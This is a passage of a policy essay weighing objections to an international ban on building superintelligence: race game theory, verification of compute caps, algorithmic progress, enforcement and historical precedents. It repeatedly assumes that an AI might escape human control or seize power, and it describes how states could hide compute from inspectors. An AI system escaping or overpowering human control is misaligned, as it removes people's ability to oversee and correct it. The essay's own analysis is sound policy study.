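(In their printed table, the column player's payoff has to come first in each pair for the numbers to match the text.)

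Let *q* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is above 1/9, so each state needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification, the means of checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

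The numbers are only illustrative, and the required trust is sensitive to them. Let *G* be what a state gains by holding back instead of racing when the other also holds back, and *L* what it loses by holding back when the other races. Holding back is better if

*q* > *L*/(*L* + *G*)

In the table, *G* is 8 and *L* is 1. Suppose instead that a general values being left defenceless against a rival's superintelligence at −50 rather than 0. *L* is then 51, and the general needs to be 86 per cent confident that the rival will hold back before agreeing to do the same. The game is still a trust dilemma, but cooperation is much harder.

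In Scenario 1, whoever builds a superintelligence will almost certainly lose control of it, so a state that joins the race can expect nearly the same result as one that stays out. *L* is therefore close to zero, and so is the trust required. On this view, the general is wrong to assume that the rival would control its superintelligence.

### A 10 per cent risk against a 20 per cent risk

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state would build. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It considers that outcome as disastrous as losing control of its own system, whether or not China can control the one it builds. Building is therefore less likely to end in disaster, so the United States builds.

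If catastrophe is the default, the same reasoning leads to the opposite decision. With the 95 per cent risk that follows from Katzke's assumptions about Scenario 1, building is far more dangerous than a 20 per cent chance that China builds. Holding back is better unless China is more than 95 per cent likely to build. With the 38 per cent risk that remains under Carlsmith's estimates, the threshold falls to 38 per cent, and many people in Washington would put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence higher than that.

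Treating Chinese domination as being as bad as extinction also favours building. Before the first atomic test, some physicists considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance with all of humanity. If domination is half as bad as extinction and either country would run a 38 per cent risk of losing control, the United States should hold back unless China is more than 55 per cent likely to build.

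The example leaves out another reason to hold back, which is that an American project might start a war. It also treats China's decision as fixed, though an American halt might make China less afraid of losing the race or more hopeful of winning it.

### Four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interested states chose to pause. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe and, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow *C* to be greater than 1. A state that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability *s*, which they set at 0.85 based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins always avoids catastrophe.

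Racing also makes a state faster, which multiplies its odds of beating a pausing rival by e^((1 − *s*)/σ), where a larger σ makes the winner harder to predict. With σ at 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, so a state that races against an equally capable but pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time.

Let *W* be 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and let the two states be equally capable. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected value of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6. Mutual pausing is therefore stable if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. If the rival is already racing, pausing alone is better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

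These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

| World | What the states do | Value of *C* if they are equally capable |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, whatever the other does | Below 1.6 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur |

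Subversion requires one state to be ahead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both took equal care, subversion occurs when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader can be careful and still probably win, while the follower's best chance of winning is to take less care. A leader's voluntary pause may therefore fail even without mistrust between the states.

Pausing becomes easier if less is at stake in the race. If the loser would still get 30 per cent of the value of a win, the threshold for stable mutual pausing falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Pausing also becomes easier if the result is less predictable. Doubling σ lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to about 2.2.

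The model is less suited to Scenario 1, where the risk is much higher than 15 per cent. If *s* is 0.2, so that racing carries an 80 per cent risk, mutual pausing is stable however bad a catastrophe would be. But pausing alone makes sense only if a catastrophe is about 370 times as bad as a win is good. This odd result arises because states in the model gain speed by giving up safety, so a more reckless racer is also much faster, and a pausing state has almost no chance against it. If instead the technology itself were that dangerous, and racing gave no greater speed advantage than before, a state would have an 18 per cent chance of a safe win if it paused alone and only a 10 per cent chance if it raced. Pausing alone would then be better regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be.

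That conclusion is too optimistic in a different way, because it assumes that a state that pauses can still build a perfectly safe superintelligence. Pausing in this model means building carefully, and somebody always builds a superintelligence in the end. In Scenario 1, nobody knows how to build one safely at any speed, so a real moratorium would mean that nobody builds one.

To adjust the model to fit, suppose that any superintelligence carries a 95 per cent risk of catastrophe, whoever builds it, and that a state that holds back has no chance of winning. If its rival is racing, a state still does slightly better by racing too, because that gives it a 2.5 per cent chance of a safe win. But if both states hold back, neither has much reason to cheat. Even if a world without superintelligence is worth no more to them than losing the race, a state that cheats can expect only 0.05 − 0.95*C*,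 where *C* is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a win. This is negative if *C* is more than a nineteenth. The result is a trust dilemma in which a state has almost nothing to gain by cheating or to lose by being cheated.

With Roussel and colleagues' figure of a 15 per cent risk, the same adjustment raises the threshold for mutual restraint from 1.6 to about 5.7. States that think the danger is moderate would therefore prefer a careful race to a real moratorium. Trust matters most to those states, and the objection is strongest among them.

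Katzke and Futerman's argument has a similar limit. They expect arms control to fail for AI in general, because civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart and both will be everywhere. If AI transformed the world as gradually as the steam engine did, other countries could keep up, so no country would gain a decisive advantage or have the same reason to fear a rival's project. The trust dilemma is therefore a much stronger argument for an agreement not to build superintelligence than for Katzke's original advice not to build transformative AI.

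### Would rivals get there alone?

A rival's progress may depend partly on what the leader does, though the word "anyway" implies otherwise. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic likewise says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is not to waste it. Both want democracies to use this lead to stay ahead, but it would also help a leader that wanted to stop, because a rival without enough chips would take longer to exploit the pause.

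Followers can also steal from the leader. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and Katzke and Futerman expect states to steal AI research and finished models too. If a follower relies on stolen work, the leader's racing speeds up both sides, so a halt by the leader would slow both. How much it would slow China is uncertain, and a halt would eventually stop working if China learned to make enough good chips itself.

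### Do leaders believe the premises?

Governments act on the risk they perceive, even if it differs from the actual risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI has been rising since 2023, and cite warnings from leading researchers, an international declaration on AI safety and the creation of government safety institutes. Public opinion shows similar concern. In a February 2026 Pew poll reported in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly.

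None of this shows that governments fear a catastrophe enough to stop. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on Roussel and colleagues' paper, concedes that the major powers still seem to expect to gain more than they risk, judging by their investment and competitive rhetoric. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman thought at the time that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead rather than AGI in particular. China may not be racing towards superintelligence either. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that it is more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models.

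Some people who take the danger seriously still want to race. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in January that AI might seize power, but also wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies. He had earlier proposed that a coalition of democracies use powerful AI to achieve military superiority and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. *The Hopium Wars* calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either crosses the finish line, and notes that advocates of the strategy agree that AI could take over but predict that they will keep control of theirs.

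If that is right, the two camps disagree more about alignment than about game theory. Someone who gives their own country a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of a superintelligence can reasonably fear a rival's victory more than their own country's failure, but that would not be reasonable at 5 per cent. Better evidence about whether anyone can control one would therefore do more to settle the argument than another model of the race.

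It would have to persuade both sides. In the earlier example based on the RAND model, a country that rates the harm from catastrophe below 2 prefers to race whatever its rival does. Suppose the United States rates it at 5 and China rates it at 1. China will race, and the United States then does better by racing too, although it correctly sees that both would be better off if they had stopped. Both governments must be worried enough to stop, and each must know that the other is. If either is not, or its rival believes it is not, both will race.

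## The objection that a ban could not be verified or enforced

Even if the American and Chinese governments both wanted to stop, each would need a way to check that the other had. Sceptics doubt this is possible, because AI is software, which a government can copy or hide without leaving a trace. Supporters of a ban answer that training a powerful model also takes chips, electricity and buildings, which are much harder to hide.

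Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned this answer into a full draft treaty for MIRI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
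| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and only listed techniques are allowed |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

The treaty's upper limit on training computation is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The treaty would let people keep using such models but not train new ones.

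The treaty measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can enter. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who stayed below the limit on chips would therefore find it hard to exceed the limit on training.

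### From the chip factory to the data centre

Verification would start with chip production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at these companies could record every new AI chip and track it through each sale until someone installed it in a declared data centre. They would also need access to Chinese factories, because China is building its own supply chain.

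Chips already sold are harder to trace. Governments could search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and order owners to report their chips. The treaty gives each country 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and move them to declared sites.

Intelligence agencies can already use satellite images and signs of high power consumption to look for undeclared data centres in other countries. But the images can't show what the chips inside a building are computing, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Spies might find out, but a government that learns of cheating this way may keep quiet to protect its source.

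Inside a declared site, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Several methods would work with existing equipment. Inspectors could live nearby and watch through tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results match. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables between them. If inspectors still weren't sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

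Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run without checking every computing job. Suppose a developer splits the run into 1,000 small jobs, and inspectors examine a random 1 per cent of all jobs. The chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. They would still have to recognise a small job as part of a larger training run.

Harack and colleagues would like the hardware to do most of the reporting, so that foreign inspectors see as little as possible. Their scheme has four steps:

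1. Hardware in the data centre produces a "cryptographic commitment" for each computation. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the data, but lets anyone check later that the data has not changed.
2. The operator sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code, and test whether the computation broke the rules.
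4. Only the result of the test leaves the building.

The neutral data centre does not exist yet, but some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the codes. It is uncertain whether these features would withstand the best government hackers. Engineers could instead attach separate devices to the network cables. Harack and colleagues think these devices might take only months to develop, but that the cost and difficulty of using them everywhere are unknown. Adding new features to the chips would take years. It would also create a new problem of trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

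The Oxford report concludes that countries could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This contradicts the draft treaty less than it seems to, because Scher and colleagues would rely on resident inspectors until better technology was ready. The report is not fully independent support for the treaty either, because Scher and Katzke are among the report's many authors.

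### Whistleblowers and surprise inspections

A whistleblower might expose what satellites and sensors missed. The draft treaty would cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against them and their families, and offer them asylum. Some people working on a secret superintelligence project might report it, since the project would endanger them too. Harack and colleagues expect less from whistleblowing when the stakes are high, because a government could staff a secret project with people it knew were loyal.

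Any member could also ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. A serious weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory, because inspections need the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council and those two countries would at first be its only members. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would also give the country more time.

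### How much could a cheat hide?

A country can easily show inspectors what a declared site is doing, but proving that it has no undeclared sites is much harder. Whether that matters depends on how much a hidden site could achieve. The table below combines Scher and colleagues' judgements about detection with their figures for the speed of an H100. The last column assumes that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations.

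| Hidden H100s | Could intelligence agencies find them? | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 320 years |

If the danger starts at 10²⁷ operations, any site small enough to escape notice is too slow to be dangerous on its own. But several small sites could work together. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to train one model across many sites with little loss of speed. Ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips each would then be nearly as fast as one site of 10,000.

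An inventory of chips helps to limit this, because a cheat does not have the chips that inspectors can account for. But the inventory has to be very accurate. Harack and colleagues expect data centres worldwide to hold between millions and tens of millions of AI chips. If there were ten million chips, each as fast as an H100, and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 could perform 10²⁷ operations in four months. Whoever had them would still need to power them without anyone noticing.

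### Transparency against security

Verification can also fail because it reveals too much. Katzke and Futerman report that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why countries don't sign more treaties to avoid expensive arms races. A deal is possible only if monitoring can prove that a country is keeping its word without making that country easier to attack.

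Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security forces would help foreign powers attack him. An army that relies on AI has a similar reason to hide its chips, because inspectors could pass on their location to people who plan air strikes.

A deal is harder to reach when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, distinguish two reasons, both of which apply to AI. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also spread throughout the army and the economy, a close examination exposes many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

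Katzke and Futerman reply that a project to build superintelligence would probably need the very largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI. They add that no army or economy can depend on a superintelligence that nobody has built. In their view, governments could further protect their secrets by keeping the chips used for training separate from those that run military AI. They also argue that governments should be willing to give up some secrets, because a race would be much worse than losing them.

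The point about dependence is a good one, but the projects are harder to tell apart than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A company may need an enormous data centre just to serve its customers, and from outside that data centre could look the same as one training a superintelligence. The draft treaty deals with this by forbidding all large training runs, so inspectors don't have to work out what a model is for, though they still have to enter ordinary commercial data centres.

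Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computation needed.

### How long would a cap last?

A cap on computation weakens as algorithms and data improve. Let *g* be the factor by which the computation needed for a given ability falls in a year, and suppose that lawmakers set a cap *K* times below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. After *t* years the dangerous level has fallen by a factor of *g*ᵗ. It reaches the cap when *g*ᵗ equals *K*, which happens after

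*t* = ln *K* / ln *g*

years. The result is very sensitive to *g*:

| Yearly fall in computation needed (*g*) | *K* = 10 | *K* = 100 | *K* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 14.7 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Nobody knows *K*, but we can estimate a minimum. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and there is no sign that the resulting models could overpower humanity. If the dangerous level is above 10²⁶ with current methods, the draft treaty's cap is at least 100 times lower, and the Sanders-Casar threshold is at least 10 times lower.

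The most recent survey of estimates of *g*, in *The Closing Window* (2026), gives a range from 3 to 60. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the lowest amount of training computation used to reach a given score fell, then averages the results for different scores using subjective weights. One commenter on that post thought 60 was too high but 3 was too low.

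At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only about 1.6 when model size and the amount of data stay the same. That is probably too low for this purpose, since developers can change both. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the required computation falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. A range of 3 to 10 therefore seems reasonable for planning, though the true figure may lie outside it.

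The price of using AI can fall even when the number of operations it requires does not. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites evidence that the price of a given level of performance may be dropping by factors of 10 to 1,000, but some of that drop comes from competition between companies and from cheaper hardware. After allowing for both, the paper estimates that efficiency is improving by a factor of about 3 each year.

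A cap on computing budgets might slow the algorithmic progress that would erode it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers adopted the transformer, a new network design, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if computing budgets had not grown. A cap would stop that growth, so *g* might fall. This is encouraging for supporters of a ban, but the estimate relies on extrapolation and covers only the first stage of training, and developers have since found large gains in later stages.

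Copying may also inflate the highest estimates. A small model can catch up quickly by training on a larger model's answers, but this does not work for an ability that no model has yet reached, and a ban on larger models would prevent anyone from building one to copy.

A cap on computation would delay dangerous systems even if better algorithms gradually eroded it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the computation used for the largest models has grown about 5 times a year. If better algorithms also make each unit of computation 3 times as effective every year, effective computation grows 15 times a year. A dangerous system that needs 1,000 times the effective computation of today's best models would then be about 2.6 years away without a cap, and 6.3 years away with a cap at today's level.

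Governments could also keep lowering the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for treaty members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. But governments would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. If *g* is 3, a limit of 16 H100s has to fall to a single chip within two and a half years to give the same protection. If *g* is 10, it has to fall that far in just over one year.

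### Restricting research and personal computers

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too. The treaty would forbid or control work that makes general AI more capable, reduces the computation it needs, allows training outside monitored sites, or produces better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. If these rules cut *g* from 3 to 1.2, a cap with a thousandfold margin would last 38 years instead of 6.

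Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to make the treaty last. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another discovery like that could use up much of the safety margin in a cap on computation with little warning.

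To enforce the restrictions, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations doing work close to what is forbidden. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them are essential. Watching that many people is feasible, but around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and at least several million know the basics.

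Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence agency to notice a large secret project, but accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could look for an entirely new approach to AI. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic and think monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible. A law could still slow research greatly without catching everyone who broke it, because most researchers want a legal job, a salary and the chance to publish. That would lower *g*, but someone could still make a breakthrough in secret.

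A further difficulty is that existing AI models could do the forbidden research themselves. Inspectors can tell that chips are running an old model much more easily than they can tell what the model is being used for. When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in 2025, they thought the models of the time were not obviously good enough for this to matter. Agents have improved so much since then that a treaty signed today would probably have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

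If progress continued anyway, the rules would eventually have to cover computers in people's homes. Harack and colleagues say the best gaming graphics cards are already nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Governments could restrict sales of these cards or require manufacturers to limit their use for AI. *The Closing Window* concludes that controlling computing power would probably become infeasible once a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor personal computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty is therefore meant to stop progress before such monitoring would be needed, and its research rules are essential to that.

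### Surveillance and concentrated power

Governments could also use these powers for other purposes. A government that tracks researchers and reads companies' training data could use what it learns against critics or business rivals. Some of the verification methods would let officials remotely shut off chips that hospitals and newspapers might depend on. The treaty's drafters suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and public reporting, but a government that already ignores such limits at home could ignore these too.

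The treaty would also give the United States and China unusual power over other countries. The two could amend it for all members by agreeing between themselves, and could admit other countries to the Executive Council or keep them out. Countries that refused to join would normally be unable to buy AI chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse, but argue that leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence would be worse. In Scenario 1, however, nobody would keep control, so the alternative to surveillance is a catastrophe, which would justify a great deal of surveillance. But if the premises of Scenario 1 are wrong, people would give up some of their freedom to prevent something that was never going to happen. The case for surveillance powers is therefore only as strong as the case for the two defaults, and a government that had acquired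 these powers might be slow to accept evidence against either default.

### Force against violators

If a country broke the rules, the treaty's members would normally begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. This would apply even to countries that had never signed. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

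Treaty members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. That promise would not bind a country outside the treaty, and one with nuclear weapons might well retaliate. Katzke and Futerman think force would rarely be necessary, because the fear of war may deter any government that understands the danger. But the governments most likely to cheat are those that do not believe in the danger, and Scher and colleagues keep the threat of force in the treaty for this reason.

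False alarms add to the risk. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 data centres, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly looking suspicious. Suppose also that a real violation happens once in ten years. Over a decade, inspectors would see about 100 false alarms and one real one. Attacking because of an alarm alone would nearly always be a mistake, so members would need time to investigate. The treaty allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, which would be enough to check every alarm if the host cooperated.

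They might not have that time. The treaty lets countries keep their chips so that people can still use existing AI. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in about four months. If that were enough for a superintelligence, the other members would have four months to persuade the government to stop or to destroy the site. After another year of progress at a *g* of 3, they would have less than six weeks.

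Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would remove most of this pressure. A country that wanted to cheat would first have to rebuild the industry, which Scher and colleagues think might take a decade or more. They decided against destruction because people would lose the AI services they already use, and because they expect good monitoring and a credible threat of force to be enough. A government more worried about war than about losing those services could reasonably choose destruction.

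## The objection that governments will never agree

Inspections work only if governments are willing to be inspected. Many people think governments never will be, because they believe AI could bring wealth, medical cures and military strength, and that no society gives up anything that valuable. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected any attempt to slow AI through regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases.

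She also quotes a more careful version, Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" of 2014. It holds that people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. This does not rule out a ban, so the objection also requires the claim that nobody can stop the work.

### What a ban would have to overcome

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne see three obstacles to a ban protecting humanity for thousands of years. One is that people do not agree that AI threatens their survival. They quote an interview in which Dario Amodei said that governments redirected whole industries during the world wars because everyone could see the emergency, whereas with AI there was only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

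Another obstacle is temptation, which grows as people build AI into their work, their private lives and the economy, making it harder to give up. Replying to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a cautious government should treat this as a reason against each further year of development, even a year that does no harm in itself. The last obstacle is the race between developers.

Even if a ban is unlikely, the possibility of one could greatly improve humanity's chance of survival. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, gives an illustrative example with four ways to survive. Each has a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed: 5 per cent for a technical limit on AI, 30 per cent for a ban, 20 per cent for alignment and 10 per cent for human oversight. The chance that all four fail is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 48 per cent. With no chance of a ban, it would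 be 68 per cent. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that the method overlooks other ways to survive, such as a world with many superhuman AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues accept that it gives an upper bound on the risk.

### Accidents and unemployment

*AI Survival Stories* treats accidents as one of the most plausible routes to a ban, though public debate or persuasion by advanced AI systems might also change governments' minds. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and no small adjustment would have prevented it. The paper's examples are the Hindenburg disaster, which in its account ended airship development, and the Three Mile Island meltdown, which did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry.

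The examples of airships and nuclear power are weaker than they look. Aeroplanes were already overtaking airships, and two new nuclear reactors started up in the US state of Georgia in 2023 and 2024. The paper also concedes that cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet nobody has banned cars or the sources of air pollution.

The incidents of 2026 partly tested this idea. AI had clearly caused them, but they were small, and the companies blamed much of what happened on operational mistakes, which sound easy to fix. The incidents did affect politics. Axios reports that Bernie Sanders cited the break-in at Hugging Face when he announced his bill. In September, a group of safety and consumer organisations including Consumer Reports told the Senate that the summer's incidents required a strong response. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), asked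 for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits, but not for a ban.

If only a disaster can bring about a ban, preventing small disasters could make a large one more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city. Since nothing terrible has happened, development continues, and in 2040 a more powerful system defeats the technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that some safety researchers should prepare to use accidents to bring about bans.

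Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that relying on accidents to bring about a ban would work. A dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so nobody would get a warning. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they want people to make use of accidents, not to cause or allow them.

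Sterri and Skjelbred hope instead that unemployment will build support for a ban. If AI destroyed jobs quickly in many countries, unions could demand a global ban on advanced AI research, and companies could not dismiss the job losses as a technical fault. The losses would have to be sudden, because when jobs disappear gradually, workers tend to blame themselves and governments can placate them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might for now favour faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects. They acknowledge that this is ethically dubious, that mass unemployment might bring authoritarians to power, and that the plan could be self-defeating if it became known.

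Cappelen and colleagues also know of no good example of labour unrest that led to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, who fought textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. The best counterexample in their paper is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. Unrest also tends to have little effect on policy in other countries. Unemployed Americans, for example, have little influence on Chinese policy.

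### Grace's case that restraint is normal

Grace wrote in 2022 that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down. They would spend a decade trying to design a safe superhuman AI, yet they considered it absurdly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She asked them to hold both projects to the same standard.

Her main evidence is a list of technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, although they were probably worth a lot of money. It includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have often adopted similar rules without a treaty. Altering the genes of embryos might make a country more competitive,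 but hardly anyone has tried it, and China imprisoned a scientist who did.

Even when nobody objects to a technology, commercial pressure to develop it can be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, though bacterial infections were killing around 300,000 Americans a year.

Grace shows that restraint is common, but much of it has been delay. Farmers now grow genetically modified crops on a vast scale, and fracking, also on her list, produces most of America's oil and gas. The vaccine example shows that restraint can also lead to a great many deaths. Grace does not expect people to avoid building AGI forever, but she thinks a delay of even a couple of years could be worth a lot, because public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly. She also argues that regulators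 don't need to understand AI well to slow it down, since it is much easier to obstruct an industry than to steer it. This supports a slowdown more than a ban that spares useful tools, because such a ban would take some skill to draft.

She has a more radical argument for people who accept something like Scenario 1. If superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, it isn't a valuable technology. Nobody needs a treaty to stop them eating sand, because nobody wants to eat it, and governments that understood the danger would need just as little persuading not to build superintelligence. But anyone who eats sand regrets it immediately, whereas an AI company can make money from every model up to the one that goes wrong.

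### Five precedents

History offers better tests than sand. The table compares five attempts to prevent or limit a technology.

| What people tried to prevent | Value to those who would give it up | How easy to see | Did a disaster come first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National nuclear arsenals, 1946 | Very high | Huge plants, but in closed countries | Yes | Failure |
| The spread of nuclear weapons | High | Fairly easy | Yes | Nine nuclear states |
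| Biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers | Hard | No | A treaty, and massive cheating |
| Human cloning | Low | Hard | No | No confirmed case |
| Mirror bacteria | Low so far | Hard | No | Leading researchers oppose making them |

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and every plant that could make material for bombs. Once the controls were working, America would give up its own weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first and would not accept the inspections or the loss of its veto over punishments. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Both governments understood the danger, since everybody had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the bomb was very useful to a country that had it.

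Governments later did much better at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Many also had a powerful ally's protection, which gave them some of the security a bomb would have. South Africa even dismantled the six bombs it had built. But the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs, and in Scenario 1 a single country with a superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe.

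Biological weapons were easier to give up. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the weapons were unreliable and the United States had nuclear ones anyway. The 1972 treaty banning them did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992.

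Human cloning is the best evidence that a taboo can work. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed human cloning. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person, even in the United States, which has no federal law against it. A small laboratory could probably hide an attempt, but few people want a cloned child, and the method used for Dolly was very unreliable, producing only one lamb from 277 eggs.

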